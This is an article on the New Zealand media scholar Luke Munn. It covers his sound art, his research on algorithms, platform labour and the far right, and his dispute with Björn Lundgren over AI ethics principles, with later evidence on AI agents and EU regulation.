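# Luke Munn: career, books and views on AI

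## From digital art to media research

Luke Munn is a New Zealand media scholar at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, and the author of six books on algorithms, automation, digital infrastructure and online hate. Munn has also written about AI ethics and language models, often with the researchers Liam Magee and Vanicka Arora. Munn's field, media studies, is the study of how media technologies work and how they shape society and culture. Its scholars once dealt mainly with newspapers, film and broadcasting, but now also study delivery apps, data centres and AI systems. On the University of Queensland's *Dr Luke Munn* page, Munn describes an approach to the field that combines technical knowledge of code and infrastructure with questions about race, class, gender and labour.

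The university's list of Munn's publications starts in 2017. By then Munn had spent years making art out of sound, software and the human body.

### Sound, networks and Berlin

By 2010 Munn had a reputation in New Zealand as a sound artist. That September, the arts website The Big Idea and CoLab, a creative technology centre at Auckland University of Technology (AUT), chose Munn as their first digital artist in residence, Creative New Zealand reported in *Sound and social focus for digital residency* (2010). For the residency work, *The Big Room*, Munn asked the public to record the rooms they lived or worked in, using software already on their computers, and to send in the files for a shifting sound piece on the website. Munn argued that well-known artists went to the Amazon or the desert for rare sounds, while many of the sounds that give a place its identity come from ordinary homes and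 offices. Munn had already curated dozens of online shows for Window, an Auckland gallery.

The Aotearoa Digital Arts Network, a New Zealand organisation for digital and media art, dates a work by Munn and the artist Sam Hamilton to the same year. On a single day the pair recorded two walks, one along the whole of Karangahape Road in Auckland and one along Kottbusser Damm in Berlin. Visitors to the web page could follow either walk, jump ahead a block, replay a passing conversation or mix the two recordings. Neither artist had a car, and the network's *Soundwalk / Klanggang* presents the piece as a celebration of staying put rather than a lecture about travel.

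Munn became based in Berlin at about this time. According to UnderTheRadar's notice for an Auckland show, *A Present Absence Luke Munn And Will Gresson Exhibition* (2012), Munn emigrated there with the artist Will Gresson, who moved in 2009. Munn performed with field recordings, electronics and small objects such as glass shards, often in abandoned underground stations, former embassies or car parks, according to nmartproject's *Luke Munn (NZ)*. ORF Kunstradio's *Luke Munn* lists a broadcast on 15 April 2012 in which an Austrian radio art programme featured Munn. Wave Farm's *Luke Munn* lists exhibitions at the Kunsten Museum of Modern Art, the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona and galleries in London and Brooklyn, and performances in Paris, Dublin, Chicago, New York, Berlin and Auckland.

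Wave Farm also names Aotearoa Digital Arts, Creative New Zealand and Terminal as commissioners of Munn's work. Aotearoa Digital Arts dates from 2002, according to Te Ara's *Aotearoa Digital Arts Network*. Munn also built its Artbase, an online collection of media art, and was revamping the site during the network's *ADA Mesh Cities Christchurch* project. Creative New Zealand is the national arts funding agency. Terminal was a space for internet art that Austin Peay State University in Tennessee sponsored. Rhizome's *TERMINALapsu.org Announces the 11 - 12 Terminal Award Winners* lists Munn among four winners. Terminal paid $500 for each new work and, according to *How to Generate PR for an Ephemeral Award and Exhibition System* (2012), had trouble finding an audience inside or outside the art world.

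Some of the compositions came directly from data, including stock market figures and human DNA. For *Packet Songs* (2014), Munn wrote code that read packets, the small units into which a network divides data, as they passed through a nearby internet router, and used them to trigger tones. The Aotearoa Digital Arts Network's text on *Packet Songs* places the work in a space "increasingly monitored and monetized" and describes it as itself parasitic, since it harvests data to make the network audible. Munn returned to monitoring as a research subject in 2024, publishing two articles on "bossware", the software that employers use to watch their staff.

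### Body and code

Nearly all of Munn's artist biographies from the Berlin years contain the phrase "the body and code". Its meaning is clearest in *swfer*, an exhibition held from 9 May to 6 June 2015 at Blue Oyster, a gallery in Dunedin, New Zealand. Blue Oyster (2015) introduced the show by complaining that an image search for "digital" brings up glowing blue grids with no people in them, and that cloud storage is usually pictured as data floating in the air, far from the hardware and human bodies that maintain it. Munn wanted to bring software and the body back into contact.

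*Code Swishing* (2014) is a working web page that the gallery projected at large scale. Three-letter acronyms appear and fade in sequence, some from computing, such as SWI for Split Windows Image, and others from dating, such as FWB for "friends with benefits". The critic Sophie Violet Gilmore (2015) traced the dating terms to newspaper personal columns, where advertisers paid by the letter. Munn enlarged the image until each pixel distorted, an effect Gilmore found almost painterly. A viewer who does not know the codes cannot tell the dating terms from the computing ones. The exhibition's title has the same ambiguity, because SWF can stand for "single white female" or for Shockwave Flash, a web animation format. Munn had worked as a web designer and animator, in companies as well as in the arts, and would have known the format well.

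For the opening night Munn made a performance, *High Touch*, that reversed the idea. Nada Crofskey-Rayner stood among the visitors wearing headphones and quietly recited phrases from the blogging site Tumblr each time somebody brushed past her, like a program that waits for an input and then carries out a routine. Some visitors listened closely, but Gilmore observed that others did not notice anything was happening.

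The remaining works were harsher. For *SeeDee* (2014), Munn burned a silent track onto a CD, applied semen to the disc and recorded the result, a gritty ticking that filled the room. In the gallery, *iChat* (2015) was a web address on a wall. Visitors who opened it on a phone found an imitation chat room where a man trying to meet young girls talked with a decoy posing as one to catch him. Blue Oyster's *a response to swfer* (2015) pointed out that neither party was who they claimed to be, and that the absence of bodies made the deception possible.

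That reviewer found the show rewarding for anyone willing to work at it, but conceded that it offered little to look at. The gallery was publishing on its own exhibition and had reason to be kind, so Gilmore's verdict is more useful. Gilmore admired the "conceptual intricacy" but objected that Munn presented the digital world as a closed circuit that nobody could interrupt. An exhibition could not interrupt such a circuit either, and Gilmore wondered whether Munn had made the works futile on purpose. The objection fits *High Touch* and *iChat* better than *SeeDee*, where a trace of the body stops a machine from working smoothly.

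### From the studio to the doctorate

At the time of *swfer*, Munn was a studio supervisor at Whitecliffe College of Art & Design, a mentor for the organisation Artist Alliance, and a master's student at Colab, the AUT centre behind the 2010 residency. Munn's master's thesis, *Digital disembodiment*, already used art to pursue a research question, asking how digital capitalism "remaps" the body and how contemporary art can respond. Munn argued that capitalism keeps spreading into new times and places, while human bodies tire, get hungry and can be in only one place at once. In this account, digital technology offers a model of a body without those limits, always on and always improving, and also supplies the means of pushing real bodies towards it. Munn imagined the outcome as a "colonized and dematerialised body" that neither sleeps nor eats. *Code Swishing* and *SeeDee* both appear in the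 thesis, so the Dunedin exhibition was also part of the degree.

Munn then began a doctorate at Western Sydney University's Institute for Culture and Society, and for a time continued teaching at Whitecliffe. The biography in meson press' *Luke Munn* dates from this overlap. It describes Munn as using "both practice-based and theoretical approaches" to study technology and capital, "body and code". The phrase "body and code" had appeared in Munn's earlier gallery biographies, and its reuse in an academic one is the clearest sign that Munn saw the art and the research as connected.

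Munn received the PhD from Western Sydney in 2019. *Approaching algorithmic power* is about how an outsider can study an algorithm, a set of instructions by which a computer processes data, when a company owns it and keeps it secret. Munn thought none of the usual ways of framing the subject worked. Scholars who treat the algorithm as code can't get access to it because it is a trade secret. Those who treat it as a vast total system find it too complex to understand, and those who treat it as a procedure end up asking how to make it more efficient, which leaves out the politics.

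Munn instead proposed looking for a logic and a form of control. The logic is the way a system represents the world, including what it counts and how it sorts people and places. Control is what the system does to steer people and things towards an outcome fixed in advance. Control happens in the material world, where researchers can observe it, so they can study what Uber's app gets drivers to do without seeing its source code. Some uncertainty about causes remains, since different rules inside a system can produce the same behaviour outside it. Munn tried the method on Uber, the rental platform Airbnb, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Palantir Gotham, a data analysis program.

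The thesis also has a historical part, on the numbering of houses in the Habsburg Empire and on punch-card machines in Nazi Germany. Munn used these cases to argue that indexing people and directing their labour are much older than the microchip, and that present-day computing developed unevenly out of these practices. This history is a reason not to treat every new system as a revolution. Munn was equally wary of treating such systems as all-powerful, because people resist them and they can fail when they rest on a poor understanding of the world or have only weak control over it. This view differs considerably from the closed circuit Gilmore had seen in *swfer* four years earlier.

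### Queensland and the Future Fellowship

Munn's affiliation changed in the second half of 2022. A paper on AI ethics from August of that year lists him at Western Sydney University, and a notice for a lecture that December lists him at the University of Queensland. TU Wien's undated speaker page, *Luke Munn*, gives his job title as Research Fellow in Digital Cultures & Societies. These affiliations may not show where he lived, since the author note for his 2022 book *Countering the Cloud*, reproduced on the bookseller Abbey's website, describes him as a "media studies scholar" living in Tāmaki Makaurau, the Māori name for Auckland.

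Munn's present post as a Future Fellow came with a grant from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds most non-medical university research in Australia. The grant was one of 100 new Future Fellowships, worth A$114.6 million in all, that the ARC announced in July 2025 (ADM+S, 2025). Munn is also an affiliate of ADM+S, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. The centre's biography, *Dr Luke Munn*, still gives the earlier title of Research Fellow and lists five books, though there are now six.

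The fellowship project, "After the Future of Work: Platformised Labour in a Hotter Australia", runs from 15 January 2026 to 14 January 2030, with current funding of A$991,302, according to the Australian Research Council's *After the Future of Work* record. Its primary field is communication and media studies, and its subject is platform labour, meaning work that an app assigns, prices and monitors, such as ride-hailing or delivery. Munn objects that this model, which governments and companies have often presented as the future of employment, takes no account of climate. Many of these workers spend their shifts outdoors, and an app that rewards speed may endanger riders during a heatwave.

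In the grant's national interest statement, Munn writes of workers collapsing, millions of lost hours and estimates that put the loss to GDP at 15 per cent. The statement gives no source for the GDP figure, and funding applications are written to persuade, so the figure is better read as a reason for doing the research than as a result. Munn will first collect workers' accounts to find out where app-based work and heat conflict, then draft a model of work that keeps the efficiency of digital coordination but takes the climate into account. Munn has promised academic articles, a policy brief for government, guidelines for the technology industry and a dataset of the workers' accounts.

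Munn bases the project on a "decade of research" into digitally transformed labour, though the period is a little shorter if counted from the first publications in 2017. This research includes the thesis chapters on Uber, the articles on bossware and a study with Giang Nguyen-Thu of delivery workers on GrabBike, an app-based motorbike service. Munn is also the principal supervisor of two doctoral projects on platform work and the climate, and an associate supervisor of a third, on the use of AI in the Australian welfare system.

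Munn's work has also returned to the subject of the body. *After the Future of Work*, a University of Queensland advertisement for a doctoral place on the project, lists as its first suggested topic how AI and algorithmic management shape "the labouring body". Munn's master's thesis imagined a worker whom technology had freed from hunger and sleep, whereas the fellowship concerns workers who still have ordinary bodies that overheat.

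## Six books on algorithms, automation, infrastructure and online hate

Munn published six books between 2018 and 2023. *Ferocious Logics: Unmaking the Algorithm* (2018), *Logic of Feeling* (2020) and *Automation Is a Myth* (2022) are mostly about what technology companies take from people's work and emotions. *Countering the Cloud* (2022) and *Technical Territories* (2023) are about the cables and data centres behind the internet. *Red Pilled* (2023) is about far-right communities online.

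In most of the books, Munn examines a few cases in detail, using existing material such as news investigations, company documents, user posts and workers' testimony. This method works well for finding out how a system operates in one place but poorly for finding out how common the system is, and several disputes about the books involve that limit.

### Getting the work without the worker

*Ferocious Logics* shares its main cases, from Uber to Palantir, with Munn's doctoral thesis. One of its ideas is exhaustion, which Munn explained in Rafael Grohmann's interview *The myths of automation* (2022). A conventional employer uses labour, paying a living wage over a long period, providing benefits and taking responsibility for what employees do in its name. In Munn's account, a platform company obtains the same productivity while keeping its distance from workers and their needs, an arrangement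 he calls parasitic. He credited unions, protests and new laws with real victories at companies such as Uber and Amazon, but expected businesses to keep recreating the arrangement in other industries and under other names.

*Logic of Feeling: Technology's Quest to Capitalize Emotion* is about how technology companies try to profit from emotion.

The distance in Munn's argument is legal and financial, and a company can keep it while watching its workers very closely. Munn examined this close control in two articles on "bossware", the monitoring software mentioned earlier. *Expansive and Invasive* (2024) maps the software and presents it as wide in scope and intrusive, as the title indicates. *More Than Monitoring* (2024) treats watching staff as only part of what the software does. A map of the software cannot show how often employers use its most intrusive functions or how workers respond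 to them.

*Taming the algorithm* (2025), by Giang Nguyen-Thu and Munn, examines how GrabBike riders respond to the platform. A 2024 conference version, which the University of Queensland also lists, describes the riders as "grappling with platform logics from below". Munn had told Grohmann about similar behaviour in warehouses, where some workers deliberately work slowly, block sensors or game the system, and others quit. These tactics are evidence that companies do not have complete control, though workers who game an app still have no say in its rules.

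### Three fictions about automation

Munn opens *Automation Is a Myth* at a gathering of political and business leaders in the Swiss Alps, where the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that the big struggle of this century will be against irrelevance. A few pages later, in a scene from Raghav's *Bullshit Jobs in China*, a man spends the night untangling a heap of shared bicycles, loading them on to a trailer and setting them out for the morning rush. He remarks that people credit the app, but the bikes don't teleport themselves.

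Munn uses "myth" to mean the popular story, common in headlines and best-sellers, that automation is a single force carrying everyone towards the same future. He does not deny that automated machines exist or that technology has changed work. He considers the story wrong, and also harmful, because people who believe a change is inevitable see no need to ask who decided on it, who gains from it or whether another design would have been better. He divides the story into three fictions.

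The first is that machines become fully autonomous. Commentators have promised this for decades, but Munn argues that real work is full of inconsistencies and unusual cases, so machines still depend on people. Some of these people are well-paid developers and maintainers, and others do insecure piecework that customers never see. Content moderation is the clearest case. Social media companies talk about "the algorithm" when they block a post, but thousands of people help moderate content, often in low-paid jobs with outside contractors, some of them in the Global South. They read hateful comments and watch toxic videos, which does them severe psychological harm. Munn told Grohmann that in such cases automation removes the worker with full pay and full rights.

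The second fiction is that automation spreads the same way everywhere. Munn counters it with examples from China, mainly Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state represses the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Munn argues that productivity and efficiency cannot explain how automated technology is used there. Facial recognition there depends on police, laboratory staff and neighbourhood watchers. Advertisements show smart cotton harvesters, but Munn describes a harvest that still relied heavily on manual work, including forced labour by Uyghurs. The same camera or harvester would have a different meaning in a place without that history, so Munn wants studies of automation to start from a location.

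The third fiction is that automation affects a generic "human". Munn examines American warehouses, where many workers are poor and Black. Amazon's shelf-moving robots may have reduced walking, but they have increased injuries because workers now repeat the same movements at high speed. The company also uses a points system and automated firing. Munn follows the activism these conditions provoked, including that of Christian Smalls, a worker who became a labour organiser. Another chapter covers gender. Developers and investors have spent heavily on automating paid work while largely ignoring housework and care. Women do most of this work without pay, and many accounts of "the future of work" do not count it as work.

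Munn combines journalism, patents, business reports, computer science papers and worker testimony in his writing on warehouses. These sources show effects that employment statistics miss, such as how a faster picking rate affects workers' tendons. The mix is also biased, because journalists are more likely to investigate a warehouse with a high injury rate than one where the robots work well and workers don't complain.

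Reviewers mostly accepted the call for more specific claims about automation. Stanford University Press's page for the book quotes two reviews. Karen Levy, in *Social Forces*, welcomed its attention to "the what, when, where, and who", and Lutfun Nahar Lata, in *New Media & Society*, praised its use of sociology, race and gender studies alongside media studies. Publishers naturally choose favourable quotes. Another academic reviewer agreed that automation has limits and that talk of inevitability distracts from improving the jobs people have now, but thought Munn dwelt too much on failures. Cars did replace horse-drawn taxis, lift operators did lose their jobs, and factories employ fewer people than they used to. Warehouses have hired many workers, but physical shops have lost even more.

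This is a good objection. Munn concedes that technology has transformed work in some places, so the example of the lift operators does not refute him, but a book built from cases where automation disappointed cannot show how often it succeeds. The point about shops is harder for him to answer, because a workplace full of human labour can still be part of a net loss of jobs. The objection weakens the Xinjiang and warehouse chapters less, because they are about how automation affects places and groups differently, and a large loss of jobs could be just as uneven as a small one.

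The same reviewer found Munn's solutions thin. Munn rejects the idea of a single future of work and wants communities to design their own. He cites the Lucas Plan, a 1970s proposal by British aerospace workers to make socially useful products, as well as Data for Black Lives and the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. The reviewer asked what ecologically sustainable automation would look like when the machines need so much electricity. The reviewer also asked why Munn was wary of a universal basic income, since it could pay for the unpaid housework he wants recognised as work. Munn told Grohmann that the book was "only the starting point" on alternatives, and the Future Fellowship is partly an attempt to go further.

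### AI agents and the first fiction

*Automation Is a Myth* came out in 2022, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed.

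Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, when a finished model answers users.

These figures are the strongest evidence against Munn's prediction. Munn wrote that full automation increasingly seemed a horizon that "will never be attained". He argued that work consists of hard problems full of edge cases. AI research is also full of edge cases, yet agents' success rate at it doubled in seven months. Edge cases are therefore now a weak reason for saying "never", though the trend does not prove that agents will reach 100%.

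They also weaken the argument that machines always depend on human developers. Munn considers development and maintenance a large part of the human labour behind "autonomous" systems, and OpenAI is now handing some of this labour to agents. The Rundown AI also reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

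That supervision is one reason part of Munn's claim remains true. People at OpenAI still chose which tasks to delegate, and those the company interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the human share may be shrinking here as well.

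The rest of the first fiction is harder to test with this evidence. A success rate on research tasks does not measure the work of contractors who moderate content, and software agents do not do physical work such as lifting bicycles out of trees. The arguments about place, race and gender also stand, because they concern who is affected by automation. If agents keep improving, those arguments will apply to more jobs, including well-paid ones that Munn counted among the comfortable.

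### Cables, data centres and territory

Munn's two books on infrastructure start from equipment that most internet users never see. In *Countering the Cloud*, Munn argues that cables and data centres favour particular ways of thinking. Engineers build them for speed, efficiency and resilience, and these goals come to look like the only sensible ones. Munn compares them with communal and ecological values to ask again what a society wants its infrastructure for.

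*Technical Territories* is about power over people and places. A territory is usually a bounded space that a group, typically a state, controls. Munn argues that data infrastructure replaces stable borders with something more fluid. He draws on technical documents and activists' accounts. Anshul Rai Sharma's 2023 review describes the book's three layers as sea (undersea cables), cloud (data centres) and fog (technical standards). Whoever builds these layers gains influence over the people who depend on them. Empires used telegraph cables this way, and Munn sees a similar contest today, in which companies such as Huawei compete for cable projects in a market full of state subsidies and intelligence interests.

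Hong Kong best shows how this power reaches an individual. Munn worked with accounts from people there at a time of mass democratic protest, and found that they were uneasy about how personal data was captured, transmitted and processed. After a camera or phone records something about a protester, cables can carry the data out of the city to servers that store and analyse it, possibly under another government's laws. An authority with no officers on that street may then be able to use the data, even though the protester has not crossed any border.

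Whether the authority can obtain the data depends a good deal on law, and Sharma criticised the book's treatment of it. Munn suggests that China's Cybersecurity Law, the US CLOUD Act and Hong Kong's data ordinance may not protect people well enough, but does not examine the legislation in depth. The Hong Kong chapter is therefore better evidence of how governments could obtain data this way, and of how people live with the fear of it, than of how often governments have done so.

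Munn adds a starker example from Christmas Island, a remote Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Australia has used the island's isolation to detain migrants, while cable companies have treated it as a hub for faster communication.

### How online spaces draw people into hate

Munn began writing about the far right after the Christchurch attack of March 2019, in which a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques. The media theorist Geert Lovink asked Munn, who is from Christchurch, for a comment. Munn later developed the ideas in that comment into "Alt-right pipeline" (2019), an article on how people come to hold extremist views.

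In the article, which draws on video testimonies and chat logs, Munn proposes three overlapping phases rather than a sudden conversion. In the first, normalisation, jokes and memes make racist ideas familiar and let users enjoy them without admitting to believing them. In the second, acclimation, users get used to one level of material and find the next less shocking than they once would have. In the third, dehumanisation, the targets no longer seem fully human to them. In *Red Pilled*, Munn (2023) describes the process as smooth and stepwise, with no jolt that might make the person stop.

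"Angry by design" (2020) examines how the design of Facebook and YouTube may contribute to online abuse, which many people blame on hateful users or leave to moderators and filters to clean up afterwards. A feed that ranks posts by engagement gives more exposure to posts that provoke reactions, and outrageous posts provoke many. When users respond, the system promotes those posts further. On YouTube, Munn focuses on the recommendation system, which critics had accused of leading viewers from moderate videos to extreme ones.

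The evidence in the two articles makes these mechanisms plausible but cannot show how much they matter. Testimonies about radicalisation come from people who became deeply radicalised. Thousands of others may have laughed at the same memes and lost interest, and a study without them cannot show how likely each step is. People also reinterpret their past, and someone who has left the far right may have reasons to blame an algorithm, or only themselves. The design argument identifies what a feed rewards, but angry users may also seek out angry posts. Separating the two causes would take an experiment that changed the feed for only some users.

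Munn accepts part of this. *Red Pilled* rests on a distinction between "the heart", meaning a person's fears and wish to belong, and "the network", meaning the platform and its community. Munn writes that online environments influence people but do not determine what they do. In the same chapter, though, Munn calls recent hate-based violence "a logical result" of years spent in hate-filled spaces. That is too strong. Most people who spend years on such sites never attack anyone, so the sites alone cannot explain why some do.

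The appeal varies across the book's four cases. On the image board 8chan, users mock everything until nothing seems to matter, and "ironic" racism fills the gap. The conspiracy theory that immigrants are replacing white people then gives them a cause and an apparent emergency that seems to justify violence. For the QAnon conspiracy theory, Munn read a year of posts by its anonymous author, Q, and found a mixture of religious faith and scepticism, in which followers are soldiers of light who must also do their own research. Munn presents Parler, a social network that played a role in the storming of the US Capitol, as a home for patriotic hate, and Gab as a home for a friendlier kind meant to last.

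Neelam Sharma noted in a 2024 review of *Red Pilled* that Munn offers no general theory connecting these cases. This approach fits the evidence better than the image of a pipeline, which suggests a single route to a single outcome. Without a general theory, readers cannot predict which form of hate will attract whom, but Munn says openly that no single diagram could explain them all.

One creator popular with Gab users was right-wing and "edgy" but banned racial slurs because they put off part of the audience. The book's most practical argument is that moderators who look only for forbidden words would miss a community like this, as would a counter-terrorism agency that looks for calls to violence. Munn therefore defines hate broadly, borrowing from psychology the idea of "inverse-caring", a lasting disposition to take pleasure in another's suffering and to resent or attack them. This definition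 would be risky as a rule for deleting posts, since moderators would have to judge a person's disposition from a joke or a shared video, but Munn uses it as a starting point for research.

Munn sees the same weakness in campaigns that teach young people to report hate speech so that platforms can delete it, because they don't address why the material appealed to anyone. In 2024 Munn made a related criticism about misinformation in the article "Misinformation's missing human" and a shorter piece for *Scientific American*. As both titles suggest, Munn thinks that proposed fixes for misinformation leave out the person who believes it.

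## The case against AI ethics principles, and the reply

By 2022, governments, companies and professional bodies had published dozens of lists of values, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, for AI developers to follow. One online collection held more than 80, including a set from the Vatican. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argued that these AI ethics principles do almost nothing to reduce the racial, social and environmental damage that AI causes. The title is broader than the argument, because by "ethics" Munn meant published sets of moral principles, not the academic study of right and wrong.

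Munn called AI ethics principles meaningless because people disagree about what their key terms mean, isolated because developers learn and work in places that neglect ethics, and toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. He considered them dangerous as well as useless, since they draw money and expertise away from better work. He proposed two alternatives. The first is AI justice, which means judging AI more broadly, by the social systems and power relations in which people use it. The second is narrower technical work on areas such as accuracy and auditing.

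The philosopher Björn Lundgren called most of this criticism unfair in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023). Lundgren accepted that some guidelines have the faults Munn describes, but thought Munn had picked bad examples from a young field whose methods were still improving.

### What counts as fair

Under the Montreal Declaration, one of the best-known sets of principles, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Munn pointed out that digital technology can help people communicate and trade while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. The word "sustainability" is just as flexible, and even the oil and gas industry uses it to promote AI. A company can therefore design a product and then choose a definition to suit it.

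Munn quoted Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) on the vagueness of such lists. The paper also compares them with the principles of medical ethics, which are very similar. But medicine has duties to patients, long-standing professional norms and legal accountability, which AI development lacks. The comparison suggests that vague principles can work when a profession has ways to decide what they require.

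Lundgren would supply some of what is missing by attaching specific requirements to each broad principle. The guidelines Lundgren relies on most have seven principles and more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance a system's performance against how well they can explain it, and adds that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation in policing.

Munn and Lundgren expect different things from operationalisation, which means turning a contested idea into something a system can carry out or people can check. Munn wanted developers to work out the conflicts in the data model or the product, though he suspected this might be impossible. Lundgren asked only for a condition that a non-ethicist can check.

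Fairness is a good test of both views. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and tries it on 100 past applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 40 people defaulted, and in group B, 20 did. In both groups, the system catches three-quarters of the defaulters, and three-quarters of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 60 reliable applicants in group A (17%) and only 5 of the 80 in group B (6%). The bank could adjust the system to wrongly flag 10% of reliable applicants in both groups. If it still caught three-quarters of the defaulters, 83% of its flags would be correct in group A but only 65% in group B.

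Lundgren uses this kind of conflict to defend broad principles. When a property is more common in one group than another and nobody can predict it perfectly, some sensible measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. No single definition would suit every case, so the principle names the value, and a requirement makes developers choose a measure, test it and disclose it.

Munn asks who gets to decide what is fair. Here the bank would decide, and it has a reason to prefer the cheapest measure. An analysis based on AI justice would also start earlier, by examining why people in group A default twice as often, whether past discrimination contributed, and whether the bank consulted them before using the system.

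Lundgren is right that the conflict is mathematical and that a disclosed choice is better than a hidden one. But disclosure mainly helps people who can switch to another provider. Lundgren concedes that the remedy is imperfect when competing products are similar. If every bank screens applicants the same way, an applicant gains little from knowing the formula.

### Developers and their codes

Even a precise rule needs somebody willing to apply it. Munn cited a study of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professional conduct but neglected the wider good of society and the planet. He also cited a lawsuit over racism in the industry and a survey of more than 200 women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. He concluded that an unethical industry naturally produces unethical AI, and that a code covering only the product comes too late. The lawsuit and survey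 show serious misconduct towards staff, but not how much of the harm to users comes from the same culture.

Munn also cited a study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, which tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All then faced 11 dilemmas, such as whether to take code home on a personal drive or stay late at work, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to their answers on any dilemma.

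The result is weaker than Munn's use of it suggests. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and warned that a larger sample might have shown an effect. The comparison group had just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code of ethics adds to that message. On the question about taking code home, only one of the 34 students who hadn't been shown the code of ethics chose to do it, which left almost no room for improvement.

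Another of their findings is more useful to Munn. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. Students may learn more from a well-known case than from a list of values, although those who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

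For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies. All six considered ethics useful, but all answered "no" when asked whether their AI development practices took it into account. Munn reported this but left out other answers that complicate it. All five companies worried about whether their developers could understand the systems, and four had taken steps to record who decided what. One team had removed features to make its system more predictable. Vakkuri and colleagues blamed the gap between the interviewees' views and their practices largely on a lack of practical tools and methods, which is closer to Lundgren's diagnosis than to Munn's. An interviewee in healthcare said strict regulation settled so many questions that the team thought about ethics even less. This supports Munn's case for law, since the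 rules worked without much reflection from developers.

Lundgren's reply is weakest on workplace culture. Lundgren points to guidelines that tell companies to consult a wide range of people and encourage ethical behaviour among staff, but a company that ignores its guidelines will probably ignore these instructions too.

The industry has changed since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness had grown and that more companies used guidelines and toolkits, but that staff still lacked training and consistent support. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence that companies have adopted guidelines than that the guidelines work.

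Developers now also use configuration files to give AI coding agents rules. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files for ethical content, which they identified using Australia's national AI ethics principles. They found such content in 39.4% of the files, usually as concrete rules. Accountability mostly became a requirement for human approval, and fairness became accessibility and localisation.

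These rules are the kind of specific requirement Lundgren has in mind. However, Gao and colleagues note that some may simply be good engineering, and they did not test whether agents obey the rules. The rules mostly concern developers and maintainers and rarely mention society or the environment, a narrow focus that Munn wants AI justice to correct.

### Ethics washing and enforcement

Munn's argument about penalties is stronger. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop any of them. Munn called such gestures ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing the product. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of 21 guidelines that Munn cites, likewise argues that industry guidelines encourage legislators to think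 self-regulation is enough. More recently, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites scholars who warn that companies can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability.

Lundgren agrees that guidelines are toothless by themselves but considers enforcement a separate task. Manufacturers already certify that their own products meet EU standards when they apply the CE mark. A company could also make a legally binding promise to follow a guideline and be liable for breaking it. Guidelines can also contribute to technical standards, which can in turn contribute to law.

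The disagreement is about whether principles lead to regulation or take its place. If a company publishes principles to put off a law, those principles are part of the reason enforcement is missing, so enforcement can't be treated as a separate task. Munn shows that companies have this motive, but he does not identify a law that legislators delayed because of a guideline.

The European Union has since gained the kind of powers Munn wanted. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Munn could point to these powers as what voluntary principles lacked. Lundgren could reply that guidelines need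 not prevent regulation, since an EU expert group had published its own by 2019, though this doesn't prove that the guidelines helped produce the law. The powers will also matter less if the Commission seldom uses them.

Self-regulation is harder to dismiss when a company gives something up for it. An example would be a developer shelving a finished model because it failed the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

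For Lundgren, this would be evidence that a company can enforce its own standards even when it loses something significant by doing so. It would also count against Munn's claim that companies can adopt ethical frameworks confident that their products and earnings will not change. Munn could reply that the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and that voluntary principles gave no outsider the power to force that decision. He could add that measurable tests belong to the narrower work he recommends. Both replies would be fair, but a company that gave up a release this way would be doing more than seeking publicity.

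### Munn's alternatives

Munn gives no figures for the money or staff time spent on principles, so his claim that they take resources from better work is mostly an assertion. He also recommends an auditing framework that lets developers check each stage of their work against their organisation's principles, which counts against his claim because a company needs principles to use the framework this way.

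Munn favours narrower work on faults that developers can measure. If a facial analysis system misclassifies people because its training images mostly show light-skinned faces, a more balanced dataset may partly fix the problem. "Datasheets" record how a dataset was collected and what its limits are, and "model cards" report how a model performs for different groups. Munn wants lawsuits, fines or bans to back up this work, because finding a fault does not oblige anyone to correct it.

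AI justice is less definite. Under this approach, organisations would work with people whom AI affects but developers rarely consult, such as children, migrants and people of colour. They would also examine whose knowledge a system uses and who has gained from earlier technology. One aim Munn discusses is decolonising AI, though he admits that it is still unclear what this would mean.

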